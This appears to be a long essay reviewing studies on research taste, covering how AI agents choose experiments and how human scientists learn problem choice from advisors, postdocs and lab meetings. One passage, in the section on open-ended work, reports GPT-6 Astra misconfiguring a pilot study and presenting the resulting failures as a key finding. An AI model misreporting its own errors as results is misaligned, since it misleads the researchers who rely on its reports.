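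This is good evidence that the best agent now outperforms strong specialists at the narrow problem of choosing which experiment to run next. But the conditions suit machines, because every task has a clean score that takes about ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts in the baseline could see their scores. Still, researchers often have to build their own measure of progress, and an agent that builds a poor one will get misleading feedback from every experiment it runs.

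The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. These habits limit what a researcher can learn from a result. For example, if three changes are made together and the score rises, the researcher doesn't know which one to keep.

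Some of this may be easy to improve. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping, and it was 1.38 times as efficient as before. However, the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved. The model also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

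Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately on 1,173 experiments from these runs. The models saw the earlier experiments in a run and their scores, then predicted the next score. Current models have closed about half the gap between predicting no change from the last score and the limit set by noise when the same experiment is run again.

A language model checked 540 final submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Most combined existing methods, so a task with a fixed score and 40 hours of computing may not require invention.

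### Picking which candidate to run

An agent can write a new training program in minutes, but running it may take hours, so the agent always has more candidates than it has time to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) use a language model, without training it for the task, to choose which candidate to run. They found that language models were unreliable at predicting scores, so they ask the model only which of two candidates looks better.

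The preference model works inside an existing research agent, AIRA-dojo, which repeatedly modifies its best program so far. Normally the agent writes one modification and runs it. Here it writes 15, the preference model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, using earlier programs and their scores for reference, and the agent runs only the winner. In a second variant, the model also runs small pilot experiments for up to five minutes before it decides.

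Foster and colleagues tested both on 20 machine learning tasks, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one GPU per run. A score of 1 matches the best published result, and a score of 0 matches the worst result any agent had achieved.

| How the agent picks a candidate | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model | 0.711 |
| Preference model with pilot experiments | 0.729 |
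| Run all 15 and keep the best on validation data | 0.748 |

No real agent could reach the score in the last row in the time allowed, because that row doesn't count the computing used on the 14 losing options. A preference model given the code and the earlier scores achieved about 40% of the possible gain, and adding pilot experiments raised that to about 70%. With either version, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score that the unaided agent reached in 24. The gains in any single run are modest. A randomly chosen run with a preference model beat one without it about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the interval is barely above 50%.

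Qwen3.6-27B both wrote the candidates and chose among them, so a stronger judge doesn't explain the improvement. In rTaste, by contrast, models gained little from ranking their own proposals. One likely reason for the difference is that the preference model had access to the results of earlier attempts at the same task. In a separate test on pairs of old programs, Foster and colleagues found that it chose more accurately when it had more of this history. But the two projects also differ in other ways. For example, a fixed score is much easier to predict than research value.

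Pilot experiments helped more than extra reasoning. On the pairs of old programs, three leading models picked the better one between 65% and 67% of the time from reading alone. Accuracy was 79% with pilots of up to five minutes and 84% with four hours, so most of the benefit came from the first few minutes. Pilots on the full dataset were more reliable than pilots on a sample, and leaving out the schedule that adjusts the learning rate during training made the choices much worse. Scientists also have to learn which shortcuts are safe, because a small test can mislead when it leaves out what makes the method work.

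### Open-ended work

These tests give the agent a paper or a score to work from. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the first round met 65% of the requirements on average. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

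An agent can learn the wrong thing from its own experiment. In a pilot study of other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In the soil laboratory, the equivalent mistake would be concluding that a gene is essential when nothing grew because the incubator was off. Experienced researchers suspect the equipment first, because most have made a mistake like this and remember the embarrassment.

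Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, although GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to judge its own results. The test is small and uses one organisation's standards, but it includes the parts of research that TasteVal leaves out.

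### Would more experiments teach taste faster?

Agents can run far more experiments than people, which gives some reason to think they will develop research taste much faster. Practice is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, and the one human scientists find hardest to meet. Suppose one way of choosing experiments succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 60% of the time. Finding out which is better takes about 390 trials of each by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Kanke ran the 415 experiments in the main evaluation in three days. At that pace the comparison would take less than a week, while a scientist who finishes one project every three years would need more than two thousand years.

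The argument is largely right about choosing the next experiment, at least in fields where experiments run on computers. In a biology lab, an agent has to wait as long as a student for a dried bacterium to recover. Running experiments in parallel also helps less than one might expect from the number of experiments. A researcher who starts a hundred experiments at the same time has only one opportunity to change course in response to the results. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra machines only add to the number of experiments between one response and the next, whereas extra time lets a researcher respond to results more often.

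An agent also has to retain what it learns from its experiments. In TasteVal and in Foster and colleagues' system, the model's weights stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns from one task is lost before the next unless someone saves it. Kanke cites other projects that run every candidate experiment and learn from the outcomes, one of them by training a model to score hypotheses, which is closer to how a scientist accumulates experience. TasteVal's rising scores come from successive generations of models and may reflect general improvement more than practice at choosing experiments.

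In one early test, running many experiments didn't make up for the lack of a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments worth thousands of dollars in GPU time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the published method's gains. The result concerns only one method.

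Fewer, better experiments can achieve more. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, built an agent that keeps a list of what might be limiting its performance, with possible remedies and a confidence in each. It tests one change at a time and raises or lowers its confidence according to the result. On difficult machine learning competitions, it reached medal level within five experiments. An earlier agent, MARS, typically tried more than 70 versions of its code without consistently doing as well. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing hypotheses, but it does show that the number of experiments an agent runs is a poor measure of how much it has learned.

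Chen and colleagues also built in a simple rule for moving on. The agent divides its confidence in a remedy by one plus the number of times it has already worked on that problem. A remedy with confidence 0.8 for a problem it has tried three times gets 0.8/4 = 0.2, so it ranks below a remedy with confidence 0.3 for an untried problem. The rule keeps the agent from spending its whole budget on one problem. But the penalty grows with each attempt even if the attempts are getting closer to an answer, and a researcher in Alon's cloud might be only one attempt away.

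Agents have an advantage over people in learning when to stop a project. A copy of the agent could continue the projects it had decided to drop, to find out how often the decision was wrong. A few hundred such cases might teach an agent to recognise lines of work that won't answer their question, provided that continuing the work doesn't take too many resources. These cases wouldn't teach the agent to recognise projects that succeed but whose answers don't matter.

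Running more experiments helps least with choosing the question. TasteVal and AI Research Preference Models don't test this choice, because people supplied the problems. In rTaste the agents chose small questions of their own, but an experiment's outcome couldn't settle whether the question had been worth asking, so Kanke had to bring in auditors. Extra experiments don't measure importance, and neither do extra attempts in the learnability score. An agent could establish beyond doubt, in a thousand strains, that the drying gene works as predicted, but it would have to ask the groups that study drought to find out whether they had all moved on to something else.

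## What students learn from advisors and senior lab members

A student in the soil laboratory who can't tell whether the drying gene matters can ask the head of the laboratory and get an answer in a minute, while doing the project to find out could take years. A student who brings their advisor one idea a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 225 verdicts on problem choice in five years of doctoral work, but finishes perhaps two projects. These verdicts are opinions, though, so a student who learns to predict them will also learn the advisor's mistakes.

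### What apprenticeship may pass on

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) describes a 1921 disagreement between Thomas Edison and Albert Einstein about what mentors are for. Edison wanted them to teach the essential facts and formulas of a subject, while Einstein wanted them to train the mind to think what no textbook contains. Einstein took and failed a test of factual knowledge that Edison had written for job applicants at his company.

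The idea of tacit knowledge supports Einstein's side. Polanyi added that a cyclist may ride well and still be completely wrong about how they keep their balance. If research taste is like this, an advisor may choose problems well but give bad advice about choosing them. Students would then learn more from watching the advisor's choices than from hearing the reasons, which is an argument for spending years in the same laboratory.

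Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson studied doctoral students in laboratory and field sciences in *Doctoring Uncertainty* (2001). Teachers arrange undergraduate experiments so that they work, and new doctoral students are shocked when their own experiments don't. They gradually pick up the craft skills that make research work, then leave most of this out when they publish. What they learn is mainly technique, but it also matters for problem choice, because a student who takes every failed experiment as a sign of a bad problem will abandon good ones.

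The best-known evidence about elite scientists comes from Zuckerman's *Scientific Elite* (1977), which draws on interviews with 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. The laureates mostly agreed that facts were the least important thing they had learned from their masters. Zuckerman called the rest "tacit information", and Ma and colleagues think it can include how to select a problem and frame a question. The laureates were recalling events from decades earlier. Zuckerman did not interview people who had trained under the same masters without winning a Nobel, so the interviews can't show whether the training explains the laureates' success.

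Academic family trees don't settle this either, because they merge quickly as they are traced back. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*, 702 of 736 Nobel prizewinners belong to one connected lineage of mentors and students, but a large share of ordinary scientists may belong to it too.

### Students of future prizewinners

Talented students tend to work for successful scientists, so a famous mentor's students would probably do well even if the mentor taught them nothing. Assigning students to mentors at random would solve this problem, but it could harm the students' careers. Ma and colleagues instead looked for a fairer comparison by following 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than 1.1 million papers between 1960 and 2017.

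Instead, the researchers grouped mentors with nearly identical records, where one in each group later won a scientific prize and the others did not. The mentors matched on 11 attributes: field, gender, year of first publication, number of papers, citations, h-index (which combines the previous two), average impact of the journals they published in, number of students, number of co-authors, topic expertise and university rank. Attributes that change over time had to match in every year until the prize. The researchers reasoned that mentors with similar records would attract similar students, and that the future prizewinner already had some extra skill that students could learn.

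The students seem to have started out alike. Their first jobs were spread almost identically across three tiers of universities, and they later supervised similar numbers of students. The comparison includes students of future prizewinners only if they graduated before the prize, so none of them could have joined the laboratory because of it.

The table shows how much more likely these students were to succeed than the students of the matched mentors. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Ma and colleagues report.

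| Student's later success | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval for the adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Both of these, and in the top quarter of their field by citations | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The raw ratios barely changed for students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize (5.7 for prizes and 4.3 for the Academy). The adjusted ratios are odds ratios, but they are close to ratios of probabilities because so few scientists win prizes or enter the Academy.

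The adjustment explains the large gap between the columns, but it is hard to interpret. It accounts for differences between mentors, but also for the student's own citations and number of co-authors. If a mentor teaches a student to pick better problems, the student's papers should attract more citations, so adjusting for citations removes part of the benefit being measured. Leaving these variables out would instead credit the mentor with some of the effect of the student's own talent, which also raises citations. The mentor's contribution could therefore be larger or smaller than the figure of 2.1 suggests.

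The future prizewinners' students also started slowly. For about ten years after graduating, they published less than the other group and averaged 28 citations a year against 37, but then they overtook it. This is what one would expect if they had learned to choose harder problems that take longer to produce results. Anyone who judged the mentors by their students' first decade would have picked the wrong ones.

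### What matching cannot rule out

The researchers could match mentors only on what they could measure, and students may have known more about them. *Social stratification in science* (Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg) describes Zuckerman's account of how elite scientists form as "bilateral associative selection", in which masters and apprentices choose each other. Suppose two professors have the same number of citations and students, but one is working on something much more interesting. A student who notices this and joins that laboratory already has some research taste. The student's later prizes would then partly reflect a good choice of advisor, and the data would look the same as if the advisor had taught the skill.

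Prizes also depend on nominations and votes. Members of the National Academy of Sciences elect its new members, and in the adjusted analysis, students whose mentors belonged to the Academy had about 2.1 times the odds of election, compared with 1.4 times for students whose mentors were future prizewinners. Academy members may be better teachers, but they can also nominate their former students. Ma and colleagues estimate that the student's own prizes accounted for 74% of the link between having a future prizewinner as a mentor and being elected to the Academy, but those prizes may also depend on contacts.

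Fame can have the same effect without anyone doing a favour. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton used Zuckerman's interviews to describe how scientists give too much credit to people they have heard of. When a junior scientist publishes with a famous one, readers tend to overlook the junior author. But laureates told Zuckerman that if the junior scientist goes on to do good work, people look back at the early papers and give that scientist more credit for them, so the old association becomes an advantage.

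That resembles the slow start and late success in Ma and colleagues' data. Matched mentors had similar reputations while the students were in the laboratory, so both groups should have been about equally overshadowed early on. Later, only one group could say that it had trained with a prizewinner. Students who graduated in the last decade before the prize had a newly famous mentor by the time they overtook the others. Ma and colleagues excluded citations to papers that students wrote with their mentors, which removes the most direct way a mentor's fame could raise students' citation counts but not the general benefit of a famous name.

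All these explanations concern success, and none of the outcomes measures the choice of problems. A student could win a prize through better technique, clearer writing or the luck of starting in a field just before it became important. The study is good evidence that some mentors pass on something valuable to their students, or at least that having those mentors is associated with later success. The idea that they pass on research taste comes mostly from the interviews. It does fit the finding that the more successful students tended to work on different topics from their mentors, so they were not simply continuing a successful line of research.

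### Postdocs and senior students

Ma and colleagues also found that students did less well when their mentor had many other mentees, perhaps because each received less attention. In a busy laboratory, postdocs and older students do much of the teaching. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, examined how much this teaching might matter by scoring students' skills, which the studies of careers did not do.

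One study followed 336 doctoral students in biology at 53 American universities, all of whom started in autumn 2014. Each year for four years, students submitted something they had recently written alone, such as a draft paper or a thesis proposal. Two raters scored each piece on 12 research skills without knowing who wrote it, and their scores agreed closely. In the second year, once students had joined a permanent laboratory, they reported who took part in ten activities there, from discussing current ideas in the field to collecting data. They also answered questions about their dealings with faculty and fellow students.

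Of the 297 students in the analysis, about 35% improved steadily over the four years, 13% got worse and then better, and the rest stayed level or declined slightly. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors of improvement. Nothing the advisor did in the laboratory had a detectable effect, and neither did the amount or quality of students' contact with faculty. The significant predictors all involved people other than advisors and faculty.

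| What students reported in year 2 | Improvement it predicted | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior students use the research literature | Year 2 to year 3 | 3.85 | 1.07 to 13.89 |
| Postdocs join lab discussions | Year 3 to year 4 | 5.14 | 1.69 to 15.60 |
| Senior students join lab discussions | Year 3 to year 4 | 4.50 | 1.39 to 14.58 |
| Postdocs join lab discussions | Steady gain over four years | 4.20 | 1.59 to 11.10 |

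The odds ratio of 4.20 compares students' odds of improving, not their probabilities, although Feldon and colleagues describe it as making a student 4.2 times as likely to improve. If 20% of students improve steadily without postdocs in the discussions, their odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4.2 raises the odds to 1.05 to 1, a probability of about 51%. That is about two and a half times as high, which would still be a very large benefit.

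The intervals are so wide that the true benefit could be modest or enormous. For the year-to-year results, Feldon and colleagues sorted students into low, medium and high skill groups, and counted either moving up a group or staying in the top one as improvement. Only 7% of students, about 20 people, improved between the third and fourth years, and by the fourth year 57% of the scores were missing. Although the researchers corrected for testing so many predictors, it is odd that postdocs' discussions predicted improvement from year 3 to year 4 but not from year 2 to year 3. I expect a repeat of the study would find a smaller effect.

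The laboratories weren't assigned at random either, so one in which postdocs argue about new papers may also have more money or better students. Simply having postdocs made no measurable difference, so laboratory size is probably not the whole explanation. About half of the 82 students interviewed described postdocs as valued mentors, mostly for hands-on instruction and feedback.

Advisors may matter even if the survey doesn't show it. Students could only report whether their advisor took part in an activity, so if nearly all advisors join the discussions, the answers vary too little to reveal much about the advisor's effect. The advisor also hires the postdocs and decides whether the laboratory has discussions worth joining. A good advisor's main contribution might be to bring students together with the right people, and this analysis would attribute that contribution to the postdocs.

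A more basic limitation is that the 12 skills scored did not include choosing a question. They included forming testable hypotheses, designing experiments and discussing what the findings imply. A student could therefore get high marks by writing an excellent proposal for the temperature survey. The questionnaire did ask who in the laboratory identified specific questions to investigate, but the answers did not predict improvement in any of the skills scored. Nobody scored the research questions, so it is unknown whether the answers predict better questions.

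A helpful laboratory can also make a student's judgement look better than it is. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, examined 239,931 pairs of mentors and students in the biosciences. Students who had many fellow students, or who wrote a large share of their papers with their mentor, published more in highly cited journals during training. After graduation, both groups tended to publish less in them. Zeng and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other, but the reversal is a reason not to treat success in a good laboratory as proof that a student has learned to choose research problems.

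### A second advisor

A student with one advisor can't easily separate what the field needs from what the advisor likes. Moving to another laboratory as a postdoc gives them a second opinion. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor.

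They scored how similar the two mentors' research was, and how similar the trainee's was to each mentor's, by comparing the wording of abstracts published before the end of the postdoc. They excluded papers that the two people being compared had written together. They counted a trainee as having continued in academic research if the trainee later supervised at least one student or postdoc, which about 60% of trainees never did.

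Those who continued tended to have mentors who differed more from each other, and to do work that was closer to both mentors' work. Liénard and colleagues call this intellectual synthesis. In their fuller model, the difference between the mentors and closeness to the postdoctoral mentor still mattered, but closeness to the doctoral mentor did not improve the model's fit. The result therefore supports training in two different places more clearly than combining what was learned in each.

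The postdoctoral mentor's record also mattered more than the doctoral mentor's. The trainee's odds of continuing rose by 8.9% for each additional person per decade that the postdoctoral mentor had trained, which would raise a 40% chance by about two percentage points. Liénard and colleagues checked whether successful trainees had simply moved to a more prolific mentor or a more thriving subfield, and found no sign of either.

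Two dissimilar mentors might improve a student's research taste by exposing the student to different standards of what is interesting. They also know different people, which helps the student find a job, and Liénard and colleagues suggest this explanation too. They measured success by whether someone went on to train others, so their study can't separate the two explanations. The study gives doctoral students a decent reason to choose a postdoc in a different area, but only indirect evidence that doing so leads to better questions.

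### Giving an agent one researcher's taste

An agent has no advisor unless someone provides one. A person could answer its questions, but an agent that runs experiments day and night would need answers at all hours. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) replaced the person with kkanbu, a store of one researcher's preferences that a group of research agents could consult.

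The agents were looking for better ways to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. An earlier version of the system kept making small refinements to whichever method was best. In the new version, the agents must write down a prediction before each experiment, along with the result that would prove it wrong, and can't change either afterwards. They consult kkanbu when deciding what to read, which experiment to propose, how to analyse the result and what to do next.

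The store contains 54 short statements, each with a reason and a confidence level, and 79 links between them. The researcher supplied 12 of the statements directly. The other 42 came from interviews in which a language model looked for gaps in the store, asked about the researcher's values or formative experiences, and followed up on the answers. One statement is "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". To protect the researcher's privacy, the interviews used an invented life story, but the researcher approved or edited every answer. When an agent asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant statements and a language model answers in the researcher's voice.

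Zhang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without kkanbu, in 11 parallel lines of research. Scores are the percentage of successful crossings, weighted toward crowded rooms.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Predictions proved wrong, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained robot controller | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adapted a controller after training | 5 | 0 |

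The store did not improve the best training result, but it changed what the agents tried. The researcher's statements list four places to look for improvements: the data, the structure of the model, the training objective and adaptation after training. The agents explored all four with kkanbu, but without it they never tried adaptation after training. One such experiment added a filter that slows or redirects the robot when a collision is likely. This raised a controller's score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest in either run. Zhang and colleagues report the result separately because it involved no training. They had picked the best of five settings using the same test rooms, so the score is probably a little high.

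This looks like a small success for apprenticeship, since a person's preference led a group of agents to something useful that the others had missed. But the agents looked where they were told to, and would presumably have explored a useless direction too if the researcher had favoured it. Some of kkanbu's own suggestions led to the failures that used the most resources in the run, and its hypotheses were right no more often than those the agents produced without it.

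Another benefit was memory. Without kkanbu, agents in seven lines of research separately discovered the same flaw in the expert demonstrations, and agents tried the same change to the braking reward four times. With kkanbu, a failure in one line influenced another within a day. But the researchers had frozen the store before the run, so these lessons did not become part of the recorded taste. A shared list of failed experiments might have helped as much.

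Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. A different researcher operated each run, which may account for some of the differences between them. Both runs also used a system that already had much of the taste built in. Its scoring rule favoured robots that cope with unfamiliar conditions, and every experiment had to include an explanation of how the method worked. Someone with good judgement had made those decisions before the first agent started, which may be why the run without kkanbu did so well.

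Kkanbu is an incomplete correction mechanism. Its criticism of proposals, including its own successful ones, changed what the agents did next, but nothing that happened in the run could change kkanbu. A human advisor who recommends an expensive failure will usually be more careful afterwards. Kkanbu does not check whether agents followed its earlier advice or whether it told two of them opposite things. In the nine cases where it flagged low confidence, it refused to answer four times and answered with a warning five times.

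The researcher may also be wrong about how they choose problems, just as Polanyi's cyclist keeps their balance without knowing how. The interviews collected what the researcher believes about good research, so a store of such statements could record their principles accurately without capturing their taste well.

### Learning from recorded decisions

Recording what researchers do avoids that problem. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the version histories of research software. These histories are made up of commits, small saved steps that show what programmers added, changed and removed. Several commits might reflect one decision. For example, a researcher who decides to test an alternative to the original method might rewrite a component in one commit, adjust the training settings in a second and plot the results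 in a third.

Gong and colleagues started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, between 2022 and 2025. They kept projects with at least five commits before the paper appeared, spread over at least 30 days, and applied several other filters. A language model then grouped the commits into decisions and had to support each one with an exact excerpt from the code. This produced 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, about 4% of the original papers. Researchers kept 76% of the decisions to the end of the recorded history, replaced 12% and abandoned 12%.

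To test whether anything can be learned from these histories, the researchers gave a small model the first one, two or three decisions of an unfamiliar project and asked it to predict the next. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 on how closely it matched the actual next decision, based on which part of the project it concerned and what kind of change it made. The scores below are averages over the three starting points.

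| What the predicting model had to help it | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 |
| Histories of the two most similar projects | 1.44 |
| Advice that a stronger model drew from finished papers | 1.33 |
| Advice drawn from the histories, with the decisions in random order | 1.35 |
| Advice drawn from the histories in their true order | 1.62 |

Advice drawn from finished papers did not help on average, and advice drawn from project histories helped only when the decisions were in the right order. This is good evidence that project histories contain information about how research proceeds that published papers leave out, much as Delamont and Atkinson would have expected. The useful advice came from only 19 projects. Some of it was about diagnosis, such as building a small test problem to tell two possible causes apart before changing the method.

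Gong and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the recorded decisions and then with a reward for matching them more closely. The second stage raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51. Even the best of these scores is well under half the maximum. However, a perfect score would not be a sensible goal, because two good researchers would often choose different next steps.

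The reward measures how closely the agent's decisions resemble what researchers did, regardless of the outcome. During training, a decision that the researchers abandoned counts as much as one they kept. This isn't necessarily a fault, because trying something and dropping it is often the right way to find out whether it works. But the reward doesn't distinguish sensible attempts from foolish ones, and an agent would score highly for making a mistake that many researchers make.

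The records also leave out most of what an apprentice would see. The pipeline keeps the code from researchers' notebooks but discards the output, and for log files it stores little more than their names and whether they changed. The model predicts the next decision from the earlier decisions alone. It can learn that researchers often replace a component after testing it, but not what the test showed or how bad the result had to be to prompt the change.

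The data also mostly omit how researchers chose their question. They have usually settled on one and rejected several others before they write any code, so the commits don't record the rejected questions or the meetings at which an advisor talked a student out of one. Every project in the collection also led to a paper at a leading conference, so an agent studying all 13,271 decisions would see researchers abandon methods but never abandon a project because the question was a mistake.

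Better records might recover some of this. Researchers uncovered the neonatal nurses' cues by asking about particular patients. Kkanbu's interviews were mainly about values, while the software histories contain particular cases but no explanations. Someone could combine the two approaches by finding a commit that removes a method and asking the commit's author, preferably that same week, why they gave up on the method and who persuaded them to.

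## How advisors stop or redirect failing projects

It is often the advisor who persuades a researcher to give up on a method. When a project stalls, an advisor can question the measurement if the assay may be broken, narrow the question if it is too broad, or end the work if it has reached a dead end. To the student, all three problems can look like six months of failed experiments.

### Checking the measurement

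When a result contradicts their prediction, scientists usually suspect the method first. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed recordings of 12 meetings in three leading molecular biology laboratories, where scientists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments. More than half (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of these, suspecting, for example, a wrong incubation temperature, and considered a theoretical explanation for the other 27.

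The scientists followed up 154 of the surprising results by repeating the experiment, changing the method or adding controls. The surprising result recurred in 84 cases, and this time they explained 51 of these theoretically and blamed the method for 33. The other 70 results did not recur, so the initial suspicion was probably often right. But the scientists may also have explained away some real discoveries among the 33, and the study can't show how many.

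Checking the method first makes sense because a failed experiment is evidence against an idea only if the experiment could have succeeded. Suppose the soil laboratory believes there is a 60% chance that its approach can find the drying gene, and that each attempt would then succeed 30% of the time (both figures are invented). After *n* failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the approach can work as

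0.6 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.4).

The chance that the approach is sound falls to 51% after one failure, 34% after three and 15% after six, when the advisor would have a good case for stopping. But if the incubator has been off the whole time, every attempt would have failed even if the approach was sound. The 0.7 in the formula then becomes 1, and the chance stays at 60% however many attempts fail. Checking the incubator takes five minutes and shows whether the six failures are evidence against the approach.

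### Making a problem doable

If the measurement is sound, the question may be too big for the laboratory. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied cancer researchers and argued in *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research* (1987) that scientists make a problem doable by aligning three levels of work: the experiment, the laboratory, and the wider world of funders and other scientists. A project can fail even when the experiment works, because the laboratory can't spare anyone to run it or no agency will fund it.

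On this view, an advisor can partly control the feasibility score in Alon's scheme. The soil laboratory gave drought recovery a feasibility of 2 out of 10. Its head could raise that, perhaps to 6, by narrowing the question to how a dozen species in a pot recover from a week without water, borrowing a sequencing machine from another department and applying for money from a crop research fund. The new problem would probably be less interesting, and an advisor who keeps narrowing the question will eventually end up with another temperature survey.

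Sometimes a field supplies much of this alignment. Fujimura (1988) described how a package of theory and methods spread through cancer research. The package combined the oncogene theory, which holds that certain genes cause cancer, with recombinant DNA techniques for testing it. A laboratory that adopted it got both a question and the means to answer it. This research explains how scientists get stalled work moving, but it doesn't measure whether the problems they made doable were worth solving.

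### Questions from colleagues

Other members of the laboratory also help diagnose a stalled project. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four molecular biology laboratories, recording the weekly meetings and interviewing presenters before and after them. In four meetings of one laboratory, the scientists discussed 22 results they had expected and 18 they hadn't. Presenters had 23 exchanges with the group about the expected results, or about one per result, and 176 about the unexpected ones, or about ten per result. Ten of the unexpected results contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, and eight of those led to new hypotheses.

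Colleagues also changed presenters' conclusions. In one talk about HIV, a postdoc drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings. The others narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of those conclusions.

Dunbar's fullest example shows how much an advisor's question can matter. A postdoc was studying two kinds of immune cell in hamsters, one that caused disease in the heart and one that caused disease in the joints. He expected each kind to go to its own organ, but he found both in both places. The head of the laboratory asked how that had happened, and the postdoc didn't know. The head then asked more specifically what the two kinds of cell had in common that let them into the heart. The postdoc remembered a colleague's experiments and suggested a shared chemical modification. By the end of the discussion, the group had replaced the single mechanism they had all assumed with two, one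 for entering an organ and one for starting the disease.

Over the next nine months, Dunbar asked the postdoc four times how the discovery had happened, and the postdoc never recalled that the group had worked it out together. A survey of what he had learned from his advisor would probably have missed this meeting too. That is another reason to give little weight to Feldon and colleagues' failure to detect any effect of advisors on students' skills.

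A group helps only if its members know different things. xcorr's *how real science labs work* (2014), a blog post about one of Dunbar's earlier papers, quotes his conclusion that people who all have the same knowledge bring no more analogies to a problem than one person would. This is a concern for any team of research agents made up of copies of one model.

Dunbar chose laboratories with outstanding records, so he could not compare their meetings with those of less successful ones. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn also point out that his findings concern fairly large groups in semi-formal meetings. An advisor considering ending a student's project may well discuss it in private rather than in such a meeting.

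### Do advisors stop the right projects?

There is very little direct evidence that advisors stop or redirect failing projects. Dunbar recorded how scientists interpreted results, as did Fugelsang and colleagues, and Fujimura studied how scientists made problems workable. None of them found out what a project would have produced if an advisor had not ended it. Several of the projects Dunbar followed failed or made little progress, but he did not assess whether the laboratories should have dropped them sooner.

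Advisors can't easily tell whether they stop the right projects either. They see the years wasted on a dead end but not what a stopped project would have yielded. Learning mostly from projects that ran too long could make them too quick to stop others. A fair test would be to pay another laboratory to finish a random sample of stopped projects, but this would be expensive and few advisors would volunteer.

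### When people correct agents

AI agents also get stuck, and their projects leave much better records. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on 769 tasks from the development of a language model of the same name, whose developers used agents for most of their work. Of the 588 tasks in which the developers recalled a serious difficulty, 76% moved forward because a person intervened, and the agent recovered alone in 23%. People diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 35% of the tasks, and supplied missing context or clarified the requirements in another 35%. They took over the work themselves in fewer than 1%.

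Correction worked better for the developers than for the agents. The developers applied what they had learned to the next task, but the agents' lessons stayed in the session or its records, and later tasks needed similar diagnoses.

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a good correction. For about six months, senior researchers ran agents on 26 computational projects in six fields, including robotics, cloth simulation and cell tracking. They checked on the agents several times a day and changed the plan when an agent was going wrong. A language model, Grok 4.6, then used the project histories to write 248 cases, each pairing the agent's original plan with the corrected one. The table lists the faults in the original plans, some of which had more than one.

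| Fault in the agent's plan | Cases |
|---|---|
| Starting costly runs before basic checks, or running experiments too small to answer the question | 123 |
| Answering a different question from the project's own | 122 |
| Overlooking a suspicious result | 88 |
| Keeping the same hypothesis or search after results had shown what to change | 65 |
| Declaring success or failure too early | 47 |
| Repeating work whose answer was already available | 4 |

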